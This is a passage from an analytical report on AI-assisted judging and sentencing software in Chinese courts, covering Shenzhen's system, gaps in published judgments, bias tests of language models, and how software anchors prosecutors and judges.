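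Shenzhen's functions are now spreading through a different channel, the SPC's unified platform, on which courts across the country handle cases. In September, the Shenzhen television programme 第一现场 (2026) reported in *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* that 23 intermediate and district courts in 11 provinces were trying them out, and that a larger trial and then gradual national use would follow. It described the results as very good but gave no figures. In Shenzhen itself, the system had assisted in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026 and more than 700,000 by the end of August. Officially, AI has "deeply empowered" these cases, a term that could cover anything from an indexed file to a complete draft judgment.

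Courts outside Shenzhen may gain less. Liu questions whether some courts in central and western China need such an expensive system, since they have lighter caseloads and still keep part of their files on paper. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) also questions whether other places can find people with both legal and technical skills. Still, Liu thinks it is worse for judges to use commercial chatbots privately, as many already do, because this can expose case data. The Shenzhen model runs on a closed government network.

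### What else could explain 744 cases per judge?

Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average in Guangdong province. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that these figures come from a social media post by the court. The court and other official bodies have published several other figures.

| Measure | Reported change | Source |
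|---|---|---|
| Civil and commercial cases closed per judge, July to September 2024 | From 33 to 49 a month | China Daily |
| Time to prepare a document in Shenzhen | From an hour to under five minutes | China Daily |
| Average time to close a case, by March 2025 | 38 days shorter | Hong Kong fact sheet |
| Appeal rate in Shenzhen, 2025 | Down 48% | Wu Lingshan |
| Judgments that a higher court changed or sent back, 2025 | Rate down 65% | Wu Lingshan |
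| Time to write a judgment in Hainan | 70% shorter | Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice |

Most of the Shenzhen figures originally come from the court that built the system, and it does not credit the software with the whole improvement. Wu Lingshan reports that the white paper also mentions better case management, more specialised trial teams and measures to motivate staff. All of these changed at about the same time, and the court has not published a comparison with similar judges working without the software.

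A smaller number of judges may account for part of the rise. Between July and September 2024, the courts closed 31% more civil and commercial cases in total, but 48.5% more per judge. If both figures compare that quarter with the same one in 2023, the number of judges sharing the work fell by about 12%:

1.31 ÷ 1.485 ≈ 0.88

The courts may have moved judges to other work or changed whom they count as judges. Either way, the total is a better measure of what the courts gained than the figure per judge.

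The 2024 baseline is also uncertain. An increase of 249 cases per judge, to 744, implies a baseline of 495. But China Daily reported in January 2025 that Shenzhen's 1,173 judges handled over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each. The increase is 50% from a baseline of 495 but only 24% from 600. One figure may count all the cases judges had before them and the other only those they closed.

Comparisons with other places don't show whether the language model helped Shenzhen's judges close more cases. AsiaNews puts the national average at 354 cases per judge in 2024, and Shenzhen's judges were already well above that, even at the lower estimate. The type of case also matters, because a court that receives a wave of small-loan claims can close many more cases per judge without a language model. The judges who handle these claims told Liu that they had little use for it.

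Fewer appeals could mean that the judgments are better, or that more parties settle, since they cannot appeal a court-mediated settlement. The fall in changed and returned judgments is more impressive, but it could also be because judges in the intermediate court use the same system as judges in the district courts, whose appeals they hear. If the system overlooks a fact in the first trial, it may miss that fact again on appeal, and the appeal judges would have less reason to change the result.

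Hainan's figures are even harder to interpret. The province's high court uses software that extracts key facts and helps draft judgments, partly to standardise sentencing. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that courts there produce judgments in less than half the previous time, spend 70% less time writing them and spend up to 90% less time on procedural documents. It describes the technology as language processing, deep learning and knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts). This may not include a language model of the kind used in Shenzhen, and older software can also fill in standard forms very quickly. The institute's overview does not give the original times in hours or minutes, or state whether the savings include the time judges need to check drafts.

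## What past judgments does the software learn from?

The programs that predict sentences, rank similar cases and draft reasons mostly learn from China Judgments Online. Researchers train their own models on judgments from the same site, or on CAIL2018, a set of 2.6 million criminal cases that the SPC published, as *The Judge Variable* (2025) notes. A program trained this way learns how courts sentenced in published cases, using the facts the courts recorded.

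Missing judgments do little harm if they resemble the published ones. If courts withheld a third of theft judgments at random, a program could still learn the usual sentence for theft from the rest. More serious problems arise when courts withhold some kinds of case more often than others, or when judgments do not record what determined the sentence.

### Withheld and deleted cases

The SPC's 2016 publication rules, translated by the human rights foundation Dui Hua (2016), require courts to post a judgment within seven working days after it takes effect. Courts do not post cases that involve state secrets, crimes by juveniles, divorce or child custody, or most cases settled by mediation. They may also hold back anything else they consider unsuitable, if the judge explains why in writing and a vice president of the court approves.

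Because of the exception for juveniles, developers of sentencing software have almost no published judgments that show how judges use the wide range of discounts the guidelines allow for young offenders. Courts also rarely publish cases of serious crime by officials.

China does not systematically publish the number of cases each court hears, so Wu and Yang, in *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, estimate it from case numbers. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order. If *k* judgments are online and the highest number among them is *m*, the standard estimate of the total is:

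total = m + m ÷ k − 1

Suppose a division has published 60 judgments and the highest case number among them is 98. The estimated total is 98 + 98 ÷ 60 − 1, or about 99 cases, so about 61% are public. When the researchers checked their method against known totals, the median error for criminal cases was 4.1%. They estimate that courts published about 68% of criminal cases from 2013 to 2018. That figure includes partial records, so the share with a full text is probably lower.

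The share of criminal cases published online varies widely by region. In 2020 Beijing's courts decided 18,703 criminal cases, and 15,540 of them (83.1%) were on China Judgments Online. Tibet's courts decided 2,907, of which 1,172 (40.3%) were on the site. Beijing had about six times as many criminal cases as Tibet, but 13 times as many on the site. A program trained on the site would therefore have little data on how Tibet's judges differ from judges elsewhere. The imbalance would not in itself make the program predict longer sentences in Beijing, because it learns how long sentences are for given facts, not how common crime is.

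Officials have also taken judgments down. In *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (2023), Liebman, Stern and colleagues searched the site for criminal judgments from 2013 to 2018, first in August 2020 and again in July 2021. Between the two searches, the number fell by 633,153, or about 9%, while the number of civil cases rose slightly. The size of the drop suggests that officials removed whole categories at a time. Liebman and colleagues describe a "sensitivity contagion", in which a few sensitive cases lead officials to remove every case of the same offence, though most are routine.

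One of the affected offences is "picking quarrels and provoking troubles", which the authorities often charge government critics with, according to *China vows judicial disclosure after outcry over plan to curb access*. The offence also covers ordinary brawling and harassment, and the sentencing guidelines include it. Dui Hua reports that judgments on state security and cults, and all the SPC's reviews of death sentences, have also disappeared. A developer who copied the site in 2019 would have many cases that one who started in 2022 could not get, so programs trained on the two copies could give different answers on the same charge for no legal reason.

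### A partial recovery

The number of new documents on the site fell by about three quarters between 2020 and 2023. 第一财经 gives these yearly totals.

| Year | Documents published (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 |
| 2021 | 14.9 |
| 2022 | 10.4 |
| 2023 | about 5.0 |
| 2024 | 9.69 |
| 2025 | 10.98 |

The Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2026 also gives the 2025 figure for published documents, along with a total of 36.2 million trial and enforcement cases concluded that year. Courts published about three documents for every ten cases they concluded.

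These totals combine all types of case, so they can hide a near-total gap in one type. Courts published only 854 of more than 670,000 administrative judgments in 2022, according to a count by the Tsinghua law professor He Haibo in Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* (2023). The South China Morning Post reports that a scholar named Huang roughly calculated that the site held 75.87% of criminal judgments from 2018 but only 8.32% of those from 2022. The overall total has since passed its 2022 level, but Wu and Yang say it is unclear whether all regions and types of case have recovered equally.

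The SPC began tightening publication in July 2021, the same month the current sentencing guidelines came out with their discount for plea leniency. This timing is particularly bad for sentencing software because it leaves the public record most complete for sentences under the old guidelines and least complete for the first years of the new ones.

Court practice has also kept changing. After new rules on drunk driving, the number of people sentenced for it fell from 320,000 in 2023 to 231,000 in 2025, according to the SPC's work report. If the mildest cases are the ones that no longer reach a sentence, a program that displays the average of older sentences will show a figure that is too low for today's defendants. Courts also hardly ever accepted self-defence until the SPC encouraged them to accept it more often, so a program that relies on older judgments could give the wrong result for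 a defendant who fought back.

*China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (Pekingnology, 2023) translates a statement in which the SPC gave its reasons for publishing fewer judgments. The SPC said that the site was hard to search, that employers had repeatedly turned down job applicants because of old labour disputes they found there, and that companies had copied judgments in bulk to build legal search, credit and AI products without managing the data safely. The privacy complaint is serious, but bulk copying is how a private developer would normally get training data for a sentencing tool. Publishing fewer judgments makes such tools worse and doesn't stop anyone from selling them.

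### The internal database

In January 2024 a separate national database of judgments began operating on the courts' closed network. Local courts had to upload their judgments from 1 January 2021 onwards. Only court staff can search it, according to Radio Free Asia's *China to limit access to court judgment searches to internal use*, which cites the business magazine Caixin.

The SPC said the database was mainly for analysing data and making policy, not for judges looking up cases. It suggested, for example, comparing lawyers' success rates before particular courts or judges, which might reveal corruption.

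Official developers could use the internal database to fill many of the gaps in the public record. Their tools might then be more accurate, but they would be harder for outsiders to check. Peng could compare the theft guidelines with real sentences because 999 theft judgments were public. If a program trained on internal judgments predicted 30 months, a defence lawyer could not tell whether courts usually gave 30 months or the program had made a mistake.

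It is unclear whether any sentencing tool uses the internal database. 第一财经 does not list it among the training texts for Shenzhen's language model. The list does include the People's Court Case Database, which is open to the public. But that database held about 5,300 cases in March 2026, far too few for a program to learn sentencing across hundreds of offences.

Some courts have also removed information from the judgments they do publish. Caixin Global's *Beijing orders courts to stop redacting judicial identities in online rulings* (2026) reports that hiding judges' names and case numbers had become standard practice. Wu Yuhao needed the names to measure how much sentences depend on the judge, and Wu and Yang needed the case numbers to estimate how many cases are missing. If courts obey the order to stop hiding judges' identities, researchers will again be able to see which judge gave which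 sentence.

### Sentences without reasons

In many criminal judgments, courts describe the facts, list the evidence, cite an article of the Criminal Law and announce the sentence. They may mention a confession or a repeat offence without saying how many months it added or removed. In a sample of 75 criminal judgments, courts sufficiently explained the sentence in only 27. They imposed fines in 73.3% of the sample and never explained why or how they had set the amount.

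Plea leniency has made this worse, because more judgments now simply state that the prosecutor's recommendation is appropriate. A program can learn from such a judgment that a defendant with certain characteristics got 20 months, but it has to infer from thousands of other cases how much each characteristic affected the sentence.

Software that infers the reasons for a sentence from the text of the judgment can get them wrong when something outside the text affected the sentence. A judge may have followed a superior's instructions or responded to public anger without recording it. Before publishing judgments, some district courts also delete passages that might provoke protest. If judges were harsher after public outcries, and outcries usually followed crimes against elderly victims, a program would attribute the extra months to the victim's age.

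This may be one reason why models predict charges much better than sentences. *The Judge Variable* cites a 2018 model that identified the charge correctly in 94.9% of cases and the sentence in 58.8%, using about a million documents from China Judgments Online. With 177,000 documents from another collection, the figures were 95.6% and 57.8%. The collections differ, and newer models may do better, but several times as much text barely improved the sentence predictions. Some of the error may also come from disagreement between judges, which more detailed judgments would not remove.

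Thresholds for economic crimes differ by province, so a program that learns from judgments across the country may apply one province's standard in another. A program that uses only local judgments avoids this problem, but in Tibet it would have had only 1,172 published criminal judgments from 2020, covering all offences. It would also preserve the differences between provinces, which defeats the aim of equal sentences nationwide.

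### How a campaign stays in the data

From time to time, the central government orders a "strike hard" campaign against certain crimes, as it did against organised crime in 2018. Police and prosecutors bring more cases of the targeted kind, and judges punish offenders more severely than usual. This increases both the number of such cases in the training data and the length of their sentences.

The following example is invented. Courts usually pass 1,000 sentences a year for an offence, averaging 20 months. During a one-year campaign they pass 2,000, averaging 30 months. A program predicts each year's sentence from the average of the previous three years. After two ordinary years and the campaign, the prediction is:

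(1,000 × 20 + 1,000 × 20 + 2,000 × 30) ÷ 4,000 = 25 months

Without the software, the judges would return to 20-month sentences once the campaign is over. Suppose instead that they choose sentences halfway between 20 months and the software's prediction, and that these sentences are then added to the training data.

| Year | Program's prediction (months) | Average sentence (months) |
|---|---|---|
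| 3 (campaign) | none | 30 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 25.6 | 22.8 |
| 6 | 26.3 | 23.2 |
| 7 | 22.8 | 21.4 |

The prediction keeps rising for two years after the campaign because the ordinary years drop out of the three-year average first. By year 7 the campaign has dropped out too, but the prediction is still almost three months too high because the program is learning from sentences that its own earlier predictions raised. This effect slowly fades if judges always move only halfway toward the prediction, but if they adopt it in full, the effect never fades and sentences settle at about 27 months.

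The software's suggested sentences can end up in the judgments it learns from even if judges never look at the software, because prosecutors may copy those suggestions into their recommendations. If the judge accepts the recommendation, the published judgment looks like another independent decision in favour of that sentence.

Real software is more complicated, and nobody has measured such a loop in China. Researchers would need to know which judges and prosecutors had seen a prediction, which judgments do not normally record. Developers could weaken the loop by giving less weight to sentences from campaigns and by keeping a set of judgments that no program had influenced. Both steps require courts to label their cases, and the second becomes harder as more courts adopt the tools.

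### Changing one fact at a time

In *LLMs on Trial*, the most extensive test of language models on Chinese judgments, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex, wealth or household registration (the official status that classes a person as rural or urban). They varied 65 such characteristics, producing 177,100 versions of the facts, and asked 16 language models to sentence the defendants. When testing a characteristic, they left out cases where it could matter legally. For example, they did not test the effect of occupation in bribery cases.

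They then estimated the effect of each change with an equation of this form:

ln(months + 1) = effect of the changed fact + effect of the individual case + error

Because the equation compares versions of the same case, the seriousness of the crime cannot explain the difference. But with 96 comparisons and a 10% threshold, about ten should look significant by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore checked whether each model had more significant results than chance would produce.

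Fourteen of the 15 models tested at the least random setting did. Models affected by the defendant's sex generally treated women more leniently, and those affected by household registration tended to punish rural defendants more severely. Earlier research found both patterns in human decisions. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. On average, changing a characteristic altered the sentence in roughly 15 to 18% of the documents, though some of these changes may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

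The level of the court and the compulsory measure (custody, bail or a similar restriction before trial) were among the characteristics with the most bias. If a danger score used by prosecutors leads to detention, and a language model treats detention as a sign of how severe the sentence should be, an estimate of flight risk could unintentionally affect the prison term.

More accurate models were also more biased. This fits the idea that models learn both how courts sentence and unequal treatment from the same judgments. But characteristics that judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation, also affected some models' output, so part of the bias must come from other training texts.

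The models were generally poor at sentencing, missing the real sentence by an average of 65 months. Most were small or medium-sized models without step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers did not let them look up the law as Shenzhen's system does. One DeepSeek reasoning model did not show significantly less bias. The test is good evidence that language models can treat equal cases differently, but it doesn't show how much bias there is in the more specialised tools that Chinese courts use.

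*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Sierra Liu, 2026) provides much weaker evidence on occupation. Liu wrote a story in English about someone who steals from patients and told five models that the thief was either a doctor or a receptionist. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor an average of 3.14 years and the receptionist 2.08. In three other models, the sentences differed by about three months or less, not always in the same direction, and the fifth gave no usable answer. Each version received at most ten valid answers, and none of the material came from Chinese courts. A longer sentence for the doctor may not be bias, because a doctor who steals from patients arguably abuses a greater trust.

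### Is it enough to leave a trait out?

The makers of Little Judge Bao can reply that their program uses only guideline factors and has no field for sex or social status. It should therefore return the same sentence for a man and a woman if users enter the same legal facts for both.

These traits are harder to leave out of a system that reads whole documents. The SPC's 2016 rules require published judgments to keep most parties' names, sex, dates of birth and districts of residence. Developers would have to strip these details from the training texts and from each new case file, and a description of the defendant's work or home could still reveal much of this information.

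Even a program that never receives a trait can reproduce its effect. In another invented example, courts have given rural thieves 24 months and urban thieves 20, whatever kind of theft they committed. Rural defendants make up 80% of pickpockets and 20% of other thieves. A program that knows only the kind of theft learns these averages:

Pickpocketing: 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 20 = 23.2 months

Other theft: 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 20 = 20.8 months

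The program now adds 2.4 months for pickpocketing, although the courts never punished it more severely. Most of the people who serve the extra time are rural. A calculator that only applied the guidelines' percentages would avoid this, but Little Judge Bao also uses past cases to narrow its ranges.

Some unequal results come from the sentencing guidelines. Compensating the victim is a lawful reason for a shorter sentence, and a defendant with savings can do it more easily than one without. A program with no data on wealth will still give the richer defendant the shorter sentence, as would a judge who follows the guidelines.

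Hu and colleagues' method would miss both problems. The program in the pickpocketing example would pass because it never receives a defendant's registration, so changing the registration from rural to urban has no effect. To find the difference, an auditor would have to compare the program's predictions for rural and urban defendants with the sentences their conduct deserved, and would need records of the registration that the developers left out.

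## Does the software change sentences and the way judges reason?

Unequal treatment that a program learns from old judgments affects a defendant only if a prosecutor or judge acts on the program's output. The clearest test would be to give officials the same files, show half of them a recommended sentence, and compare the results. Researchers who study a system in daily use have to work with whatever cases it handled, so their figures are harder to interpret.

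### Cases with and without the 206 system

*Access to technology, access to justice* (Wu and Lin, 2025) draws on fieldwork and exclusive data from Shanghai's procuratorate to examine how prosecutors and judges use the city's 206 system in three settings at different stages of a criminal case. Their summary for general readers, *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, describes a prosecutor who opens a theft case and within minutes gets similar cases, advice on detention and a likely sentence. The program uses more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven him.

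Cases handled with the software took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with its help and 65.6% of those made without it. Wu and Lin add that the system seems to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentences more consistent, though the summary gives no figures for either.

A gap of 10.2 percentage points could be due to chance if the samples were small. With 100 recommendations in each group, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in nine even if the software had no effect. With 1,000 in each group, it would almost never occur. A whole city's procuratorate should have enough cases to rule out chance, so the more serious concern is that the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

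In an invented example, judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in difficult ones, whether or not the prosecutor used software. Prosecutors use it more often in simple cases. Judges therefore accept a larger share of the recommendations made with software, even though the software has no effect on whether they accept them.

| Group | Share of simple cases | Recommendations accepted |
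|---|---|---|
| With software | 86% | 0.86 × 80% + 0.14 × 50% = 75.8% |
| Without software | 52% | 0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 50% = 65.6% |

The software has no effect in this example, yet the acceptance rates are the same as those from Shanghai. A difference in the mix of cases could also explain the time saved, because simple cases are quicker.

Wu and Lin list how officials use the system as one of its problems. If prosecutors could choose when to use it, they may have preferred common offences such as theft, for which it has many past cases. If the cases decided without the software came from before it was introduced, comparing them with cases that used it would also reflect other changes since then, including the spread of plea leniency.

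Both acceptance rates are far below the 2021 national rate, which was almost 97% and so could not rise by ten points. The Shanghai figures may come from earlier years, or they may count only recommendations that judges adopted unchanged. Either way, they are weak evidence of how much the software adds now that judges accept nearly all recommendations.

Prosecutors and judges may also agree because they consult the same software. The 206 system also serves the courts and can show a judge a reference sentence. Suppose the program fails to account for a defendant's voluntary surrender and predicts 20 months when 14 would be right. If the prosecutor and judge both trust it, they will agree, and the defendant will serve six months too long.

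A more innocent explanation is that the program, which is trained on past sentences, can show prosecutors what judges usually give. Judges would then accept more recommendations without changing their own practice. An acceptance rate cannot distinguish this from judges following the software, because it records only whether sentences matched recommendations. Researchers could instead compare similar cases from before and after the software arrived. Recommendations should have changed under either explanation, but final sentences should have changed only if judges have moved towards the software.

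Agreement has some value, because a suspect who pleads guilty in return for a proposed sentence is better off if the court then imposes it. But two officials can agree on a sentence that the defendant does not deserve.

The 23% saving in time may come entirely from work other than sentencing, since the system also checks evidence and transfers files between agencies. It would shorten a 30-day case to about 23 days. A suspect in custody would wait about a week less, which is a benefit unless the prosecutor saved the time by reading the file less carefully.

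### Anchoring, blame and the defence

Wu and Lin's fieldwork left them worried about anchoring. They report that prosecutors who see the program's recommendation first find it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts of the case call for a different sentence.

Even a meaningless number can have this effect. *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China* (Chen and Li, 2018) describes how a roll of the dice shifted the sentences that German legal professionals chose. Psychologists have two main explanations. People may start from the number and stop adjusting too soon, or the number may bring to mind the facts that fit it. A prosecutor who sees 30 months may pay more attention to the defendant's criminal record, while one who sees 18 months may notice that he repaid the victim.

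Researchers can measure the effect by showing different numbers to two groups who read the same file:

anchoring index = difference between the groups' average sentences ÷ difference between the numbers shown

Suppose judges who first see 18 months sentence a thief to an average of 22 months, and judges who first see 30 months sentence him to an average of 26. The index is the 4-month difference between the sentences divided by the 12-month difference between the numbers the judges saw, or about 0.33. An index of 0 would mean that the judges ignored the number, and 1 would mean that their sentences changed by as much as the number did.

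Moving some way towards the program's number is reasonable if the number contains information. A newly appointed prosecutor who has never handled a fraud case may well do better by staying close to the sentences courts usually give. But he may also stop looking for reasons to disagree, and so stay close to them even when the program has missed something.

Officials may also follow the number deliberately. Wu and Lin warn that when a sentence turns out to be wrong, officials can use the system's complexity to blame the algorithm or its developer. An official who departs from the recommendation has no such excuse. In fieldwork on deviation warnings, Luo found similar pressure on judges, who had to justify departures to court leaders.

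An official who is anchored by the program's recommendation and one who follows it to protect himself may choose the same sentence, but they need different remedies. A warning that the program is unreliable for a certain offence might lead the anchored official to correct himself, but the other would still follow it as long as his superiors expected him to. An experiment could separate the two causes by letting some officials depart from the recommendation without their superiors finding out. If the recommendation still influenced that group, anchoring would be the more likely cause.

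Wu and Lin are also concerned that defence lawyers have no access to the 206 system and often do not know that a prosecutor has used it. A lawyer can still argue for a shorter sentence in the usual way. But if the program failed to record that the victim had forgiven the defendant, the lawyer cannot point out that the prosecutor's recommendation was based on a mistake.

### A study of 520 sentences

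A prosecutor's recommendation can anchor a judge's decision whether or not a program produced it. Lin and colleagues analysed 520 sentences and found that the procuratorate's recommendation markedly influenced prison terms, fines and the length of probation. They also found that this influence may be weaker if the court changes the conviction, the sentencing circumstances change at trial, or the defendant has a lawyer.

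A prosecutor's recommendation can be close to the judge's sentence without having influenced it. Both read the same file and apply the same guidelines, so in a simple theft they might independently arrive at nine months. In plea cases, the law also generally requires courts to adopt the recommendation, so a judge who does so may be following the law rather than showing a cognitive bias.

Shared rules explain the result on fines less convincingly. In Peng's theft study, the listed factors explained fines much less well than prison terms, so two officials working separately would be more likely to choose different fines. If judges' fines still closely match those the prosecutors recommend, the judges are probably starting from the prosecutors' recommendation, unless both offices know an informal local scale.

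Not all the exceptions that Lin and colleagues report are evidence of anchoring. A judge should change the sentence if he convicts the defendant of a less serious crime or if the defendant compensates the victim just before the trial, whether or not the recommendation has influenced him. The result for lawyers is more interesting because a lawyer can give the judge a second number to consider even when the facts and the charge stay the same. However, defendants with lawyers may also be richer and better able to pay compensation, which would give judges another reason to depart from the recommendation.

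If lawyers do weaken the effect, keeping them away from the software has another drawback, because the person best placed to challenge the recommended sentence knows the least about where it came from.

### From the prosecutor's screen to the judgment

In a plea case, a program's prediction can reach the final judgment by this route:

1. The program displays a likely sentence, and the prosecutor uses it as a starting point.
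2. The prosecutor may show the prediction to the suspect. In an example that Wu and Lin give, he says that the system predicts three to five years and offers to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea.
3. The suspect signs a statement accepting the proposed sentence, and the prosecutor sends it to the court as his recommendation.
4. The judge reads the recommendation together with the file. In Shanghai, he may also see a reference sentence from the same system.
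5. If the judge drafts a very different sentence, he may get a deviation warning in courts that use them.
6. The judgment often records only that the recommendation was appropriate, without mentioning the program.

The prosecutor's offer can mislead the suspect even if the prosecutor is honest. Most Chinese criminal cases end in plea leniency, so a program that averages past sentences is averaging mostly discounted ones. Its range of three to five years may already include the discount for pleading guilty, in which case the prosecutor would be presenting the usual sentence as a concession. Developers could avoid this by making separate predictions for defendants who plead guilty and those who do not, but the second group is now so small that its predictions would be based on few cases.

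The program's influence may weaken as it passes from one official to the next. In a hypothetical case, the program predicts 24 months, while the prosecutor and the judge would each have chosen 20 on their own. The prosecutor compromises and recommends 22. The judge then compromises between 20 and 22 and gives 21, which is one month more than he would have chosen alone, although the program predicted four months more.

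If the judge also sees the program's 24 months on his own screen, he may average all three numbers and give 22 months. The program's number and the prosecutor's recommendation look like two separate reasons for a longer sentence, but both come from the same prediction. If the program was wrong, the prosecutor's recommendation would make the mistake look more credible.

### What judges use and what they write down

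The software's influence on judges would be hard to detect by reading their judgments or asking them about it. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) showed that a past case can strongly affect a decision without appearing in the written reasons.

In the spring of 2016, researchers asked judges from Zhejiang province to decide an appeal before the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. They adapted it from the real case of a Yugoslav general who had helped an army that committed such crimes. The judges had to decide whether he was guilty of aiding the crimes if his help was substantial but not specifically directed at them. They had 50 minutes to read the material on a computer, which recorded what they looked at, and to write brief reasons.

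The researchers randomly gave each judge one of three precedents, which strongly favoured the general, weakly favoured him or weakly went against him. Of the judges who received the strongly favourable precedent, 60% overturned his conviction, compared with 14% and 18% in the other two groups. The judges spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on statutes, and 68% opened the precedent before the statute. But only 29% mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

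The final sample was only 48 judges, an average of 16 for each precedent, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The judges were volunteers at a training college, and only one had previous knowledge of international criminal law. They may have relied on the precedent more than they would in a theft case, where they know the rules and the usual sentences. The experiment also did not test sentencing or any kind of AI.

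The Zhejiang experiment casts doubt on two easy ways of measuring the software's influence. Counting the judgments that mention the software can miss its influence, because a judge who adopts a program's number can give the usual guideline factors as his reasons. Asking judges may also be unreliable. In a 2004 survey of 130 judges in Guangdong, which Liu and colleagues cite, 52.3% said that past cases barely influenced their decisions and 9.8% said that past cases had no influence at all. The experiment suggests that judges may underestimate such influences or be reluctant to admit them.

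### A different reading, but the same sentence

Chen and Li tested whether hearing about another court's decision affects both a judge's interpretation of the law and the sentence. In the summer of 2015 they surveyed judges in 19 courts and received 407 completed questionnaires. The questionnaire described a woman who had lived with her boyfriend for three months. He often assaulted her, and she stabbed him to death while he slept. Under an SPC opinion, courts may give a lighter sentence to a "long-term" victim of domestic abuse who kills the abuser.

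About half of the judges, chosen at random, also read that a court in Henan had recently been lenient in a similar case, in which the couple had lived together for two months. Among the judges who gave an opinion, 83% of those who knew about the Henan case thought the rule on leniency applied, compared with 74% of the others. Chen and Li found no detectable difference in the length of the sentences the two groups chose.

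One possible reason is that the questionnaire described the Henan defendant's sentence only as lenient and did not say how many months she received. It did give a number for the length of the relationship, which Chen and Li suggest may have anchored the judges' idea of "long-term". If so, the judges responded to that number but had no number of months, such as a sentencing calculator provides, to influence the sentence.

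The effect on sentences may also have been too small to detect. Judges who thought that leniency applied gave shorter sentences, but the Henan case changed the answers of only about 9% of judges. If leniency reduced a sentence by three years, the group's average sentence would fall by just over three months. A change of that size is easy to miss when individual sentences differ by years.

Or the judges may have decided on the sentence first, as some in Peng's theft study did. The Criminal Law allows three to ten years for a killing in less serious circumstances, so a sympathetic judge could be lenient without relying on the special rule. The rule would then affect how the judge explained the sentence more than the sentence itself.

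Chen and Li repeated the experiment with 385 law students and found a similar effect, so experience as a judge probably doesn't explain why the judges followed the Henan court. Experience may not protect them from such influence either. The judges who had passed the bar examination were more likely to be swayed than those who had not.

Similar-case search shows the user the sentence in each past case, which was missing from the Henan example, and those sentences influenced the law students in Wang and colleagues' experiment. A calculator could change the number of months without changing the judge's view of the law, which would be the opposite of the effect in the Henan case.

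### When a language model writes the reasons

In Shenzhen, a language model drafts the reasons after the judge has made an initial decision. Liu and Li suspect that those reasons can reinforce the judge's first view, including any mistake in it.

Writing out the reasons for a decision can test it. A judge who intends to reject a claim of self-defence may discover, when he tries to explain why, that the evidence supports it. If a model can write a fluent explanation for whichever result he chooses, he may never notice the problem. In HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), Liu says it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want". He thinks this convenience may make judges reflect less on their decisions.

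In an experiment with real judges, Liu and Li tested whether language models reinforce judicial bias, and they described the evidence as mixed. The HKU Bulletin reports the result more strongly, as a finding that the models may reinforce bias. The researchers' own description is the better guide, so reinforcement is a plausible hypothesis that still needs support.

A draft could also help a judge see that he is wrong. He may reconsider if the model retrieves a legal provision he had forgotten, or if the only provision it finds to support his decision is irrelevant. This depends largely on whether the software flags weak support or hides it. A confident draft that hides the weakness is worse than no draft, because the judge would have had to think about the problem to write his own.

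The effect may be smaller in routine criminal cases, where judges write so little about the sentence that the model has hardly any reasoning to replace. The model could encourage judges to write more, and readers might then assume that a judge who gave detailed reasons had thought carefully about the sentence, whether or not that was true.

### Comparing courts over time

None of these studies isolates the software's effect on sentences. The Shanghai groups may contain different kinds of cases. Lin and colleagues studied prosecutors' recommendations regardless of how they were produced, and judges in the experiments with precedents did not see a program's number.

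Researchers could better estimate the software's effects by comparing Chinese courts that adopted it at different times. Zuo (2025), in *Algorithm as Manager*, does this for another kind of court software, the algorithms that assign cases to judges. The paper uses 66 million case documents to compare courts in provinces that had already switched from manual assignment with courts in provinces that had not yet switched. It is a preliminary draft, so the estimates may change.

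After provinces introduced random assignment, a standardised index of judicial effort fell by 0.114, mainly because judgments became shorter and cited fewer legal provisions. An index of court performance fell by 0.054, mainly because appeals increased. Under random assignment, the difficulty of a judge's cases was no longer related to his experience. Provinces that used machine learning to assign cases saw no significant change in either index. Zuo suggests that those programs largely copied the way people had assigned cases before.

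In a similar study of sentencing calculators, researchers could examine whether sentences for comparable thefts became more uniform after courts adopted one. Comparing these courts with courts that had no calculator could partly separate the software's effects from those of national reforms, such as the 2021 sentencing guidelines, which would affect both groups. Researchers could also use the measure from Wu Yuhao's study of Beijing to check whether the judge's identity came to matter less.

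Researchers could measure the software's effect on sentences only if courts disclosed when they introduced each tool and published enough judgments with the judges' names. Researchers would also need to know whether the local prosecutors were using the same program. Otherwise they could classify a court as having no software even though its judges were adopting prosecutors' recommendations that the program had produced.

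Zuo's measure of effort would not work for judges who use language models, because a judge who spends two minutes on a case can now issue a long judgment with many citations. Researchers would have to measure something the model does not produce, such as how often judges change their initial decision or how much of a draft they rewrite.

### Should judges decide first?

Wu and Lin argue that many of the risks come from how courts use AI and that simple procedural safeguards could reduce them. Their suggestions include having judges form an initial opinion before they consult the software and giving the defence access to the same tools.

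Part of the argument for having judges decide before they see the program's estimate is statistical. If a judge's estimate is four months too high and the program's is two months too low, the average is only one month too high. Errors are more likely to cancel out this way when the judge hasn't seen the program's estimate, because a judge who starts with the program's number has a less independent opinion to compare it with.

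A court could put this into practice by asking the judge to enter a provisional sentence and displaying the program's number only after he had saved it. He could then change his mind and record why. The saved numbers would also show how much the program had influenced him:

shift = (final sentence − first sentence) ÷ (program's number − first sentence)

A judge who first enters 20 months, sees the program recommend 30 and settles on 24 has moved 0.4 of the way towards the program's figure. If most judges in a court moved nearly all the way, their superiors would have reason to doubt that they were still judging independently. The Shenzhen court's guidelines call for systems that record the decision process as it happens and keep a complete log of what AI agents do. Courts that follow them could probably collect all three figures with little extra work.

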